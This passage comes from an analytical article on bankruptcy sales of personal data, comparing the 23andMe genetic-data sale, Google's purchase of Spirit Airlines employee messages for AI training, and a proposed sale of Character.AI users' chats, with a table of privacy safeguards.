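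Richards could not rule out that the sale would break some laws unless the buyer got customers' consent. He relied mainly on state laws that forbid companies to transfer genetic data without explicit consent, and on laws against unfair and deceptive practices. He thought the sale was less likely to violate general state privacy laws, because those laws make exceptions for bankruptcies.

The comparison is least helpful to Character.AI's users here. Several states have laws specifically for genetic data, but the states' coalition has no equivalent law for intimate chats and has to apply rules on health data, sensitive data and deception instead.

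Richards concluded that the drawbacks of the sale outweighed its benefits unless customers consented. He recommended that the buyer receive or use a customer's data only after that customer opted in, and that the data of those who did not agree be deleted. He also wanted actual notice to every user, a way to close the accounts of people who had died, and a buyer that would resist police requests for data. Character.AI has had many millions of users since it opened in 2022, so some of its accounts must also belong to people who have died, but nobody seems to have said what should happen to those accounts.

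### What the buyer promised and why California lost

TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, beat the drug maker Regeneron to buy the company with a bid of $305 million.

When 23andMe announced the deal in June 2025, it said TTAM had agreed to keep the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data or withdraw from research at any time. TTAM would email all customers at least two business days before the closing and set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days after it. It also agreed not to transfer the genetic data in a later bankruptcy or change of ownership unless the new owner adopted TTAM's policies and obeyed the law.

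These promises covered much of what Richards wanted, but not the opt-in. The bankruptcy judge, Brian Walsh, approved the sale later that month, and the data of customers who ignored the email went to TTAM with the business. Two business days is very short notice for a decision about one's genome, but customers who missed the email could still delete their data later, although this would not undo research that had already used it.

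Many customers asked 23andMe to delete their data before they got the email. The interim chief executive told Congress in June 2025 that 1.9 million people, around 15% of customers, had requested deletion since the bankruptcy filing. An opt-out from the Character.AI sale might remove more accounts than the 5% assumed earlier. If 15% opted out, about 16.1 million of the 18.9 million US accounts with an adult age would go to the buyer. But the 23andMe bankruptcy was in the news for weeks and attorneys general publicly urged people to delete their data, so Character.AI would probably see a lower rate.

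23andMe also took the unusual step of moving the business into a new subsidiary and selling that subsidiary to TTAM, which let it argue that the genetic data had not gone to an outside company. California thought the arrangement got around its law requiring consent, and appealed.

On 29 September 2026, a federal district judge in Missouri refused to undo the sale, Atkins (2026) reported. The judge ruled that California lacked standing (the right to bring a particular challenge in court, which usually requires an injury of one's own). The judge also upheld the bankruptcy court's findings of good faith because they were not clearly wrong.

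The ruling does not bind the courts that would hear an appeal in the Character.AI case, but the company would certainly cite it, and it adds a serious risk to the states' plans. A state can object at a sale hearing, have the judge consider its arguments, and still have no right to appeal if it loses. A higher court might therefore never consider whether the sale was lawful.

The US Trustee would be in a stronger position to appeal, because the Bankruptcy Code gives that office a right to be heard on any issue in a case. A user who had objected could also point to her own chats as her stake in the sale. Nobody has publicly reported that either plans to appeal. The safest time for the states to win protection is before Judge Shannon signs the sale order. Delaware won protection before the sale order was signed in the 23andMe case.

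### Spirit Airlines and the messages of its employees

Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026, and Google won an auction for its internal data in August. This is the only one of the five cases in which the buyer wanted the messages for training AI and had no interest in running the business.

The agreement filed on 14 August covered 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messages, 175,658 employee records, 3.4 million payroll records and 148,018 tax forms, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. It excluded customer data, including 97.5 million profiles and nearly 16 million chat sessions, but Spirit kept the right to sell its customer list separately to hotel and travel companies.

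By November the volumes had grown to about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, according to Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026). The price was still $10 million, or about 0.4 cents per email or Teams item.

The bidding offers a rare hint of how much identifying information adds to the price of data. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, bid $5.2 million for the scrubbed data, then $7 million if it could take the raw files and anonymise them itself. Some of the 35% increase was presumably an attempt to beat Google. Still, a buyer of Character.AI's chats might pay more for the version that identifies people.

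Google said it would receive no personal information, because an outside firm would remove it first. Under the August agreement, Google could choose that firm, had to pay it and could comment on its work. The firm had to preserve the links between records, so a mechanic's emails, repair tickets and payroll entries would all carry the same code. These links make the data useful for training an AI agent to follow a task through several systems, but they also make the mechanic easier to identify.

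The Association of Flight Attendants objected that removing names from records does not make their contents less confidential, according to Hindustan Times' *Spirit Flight Attendants Fight Google’s Data Bid for AI*. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, noted in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that the agreement dealt with consumers' privacy but did not mention employees'.

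This gap comes from the Bankruptcy Code, whose definition of personally identifiable information covers only what people provide as consumers. Employees write emails to do their jobs, so their messages do not fit that definition easily, as a legal alert published by Mondaq explains. The ombudsman's role under the Code also centres on promises to consumers.

Suppose a flight attendant booked a family holiday on Spirit and later emailed her manager about a miscarriage. The Code treats the email address in her booking as personally identifiable information. The same section probably doesn't protect her message about the miscarriage, although she would surely care about it more. Most general state privacy laws leave the same gap because they exclude people acting as employees, though California's covers them.

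Character.AI's users are consumers, so they at least start on the right side of this line. Unlike those users, the flight attendants had a union with lawyers and 55,000 members. Unions for pilots and mechanics joined the objection in September. More than 120 members of Congress raised concerns on 8 October, three days after the ombudsman had recommended approval with passengers' personal information excluded, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers raise alarm at Google plan to acquire Spirit Airlines data*.

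Google agreed to stricter terms for the Spirit Airlines data sale in November. The sale now excludes medical records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary files, identity documents, payroll and union grievances. Tonic AI must remove identifying details under an international standard, ISO 27559. An independent verifier, chosen in consultation with the unions, will review the result, and Google may not try to re-identify anyone (Shepardson, in *Google agrees to addition privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*). Google can withdraw if this process removes more than 8% of the data.

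Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November 2026, according to CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*.

If Smirks and Pangs ever licensed chats to an AI developer, the independent check would be worth copying. The 8% clause would be worth avoiding because it lets the buyer back out if cleaning removes more than that share of the data, which gives the seller a reason to want less thorough cleaning. Removing everything sensitive from Character.AI's chats could easily take out more than 8%.

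### The safeguards compared

Barnes & Noble warned that privacy conditions would ruin its deal and then went ahead with an opt-out. Google accepted a long list of exclusions without lowering its price. General Wireless took a small fraction of the data it had wanted. These cases suggest that Judge Shannon shouldn't give too much weight to a similar warning from Smirks and Pangs.

But the buyers in those earlier sales either didn't need much of the data or were large companies making a minor purchase. Smirks and Pangs has no other business, and it needs active users' chats to run this one. A rule that removes every old conversation is therefore much more likely to drive the company away than conditions on unused accounts, resale and old privacy choices.

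The table's Toysmart column gives the terms of the 2000 settlement, except for the deletion entry, which gives the final result. The last column covers what was publicly known about the Character.AI sale as of 5 December 2026.

| Safeguard | Toysmart | Borders | RadioShack | 23andMe | Spirit Airlines | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer in the same line of business | Required | Yes | Yes | Yes, led by the co-founder | No | Buyer plans to run the service but has no earlier business |
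| Buyer adopts the old policy | Required | A similar policy | Yes | Yes | No | Not in the November agreement, according to the states |
| Opt-out | No | Yes, within 15 days | Yes | Only by deleting data | No | None known |
| Opt-in | For new uses only | Proposed for older data, not adopted | No | Recommended, not adopted | No | None known |
| Deletion | Whole list | Data the buyer doesn't need | Most of the data | At a customer's request | No, but sensitive records stay out | Data legally due for deletion before closing stays out; no known plan for under-18 accounts |
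| Removal of identifying details | No | No | Some, such as phone numbers | No | Yes, with an independent check | None known |
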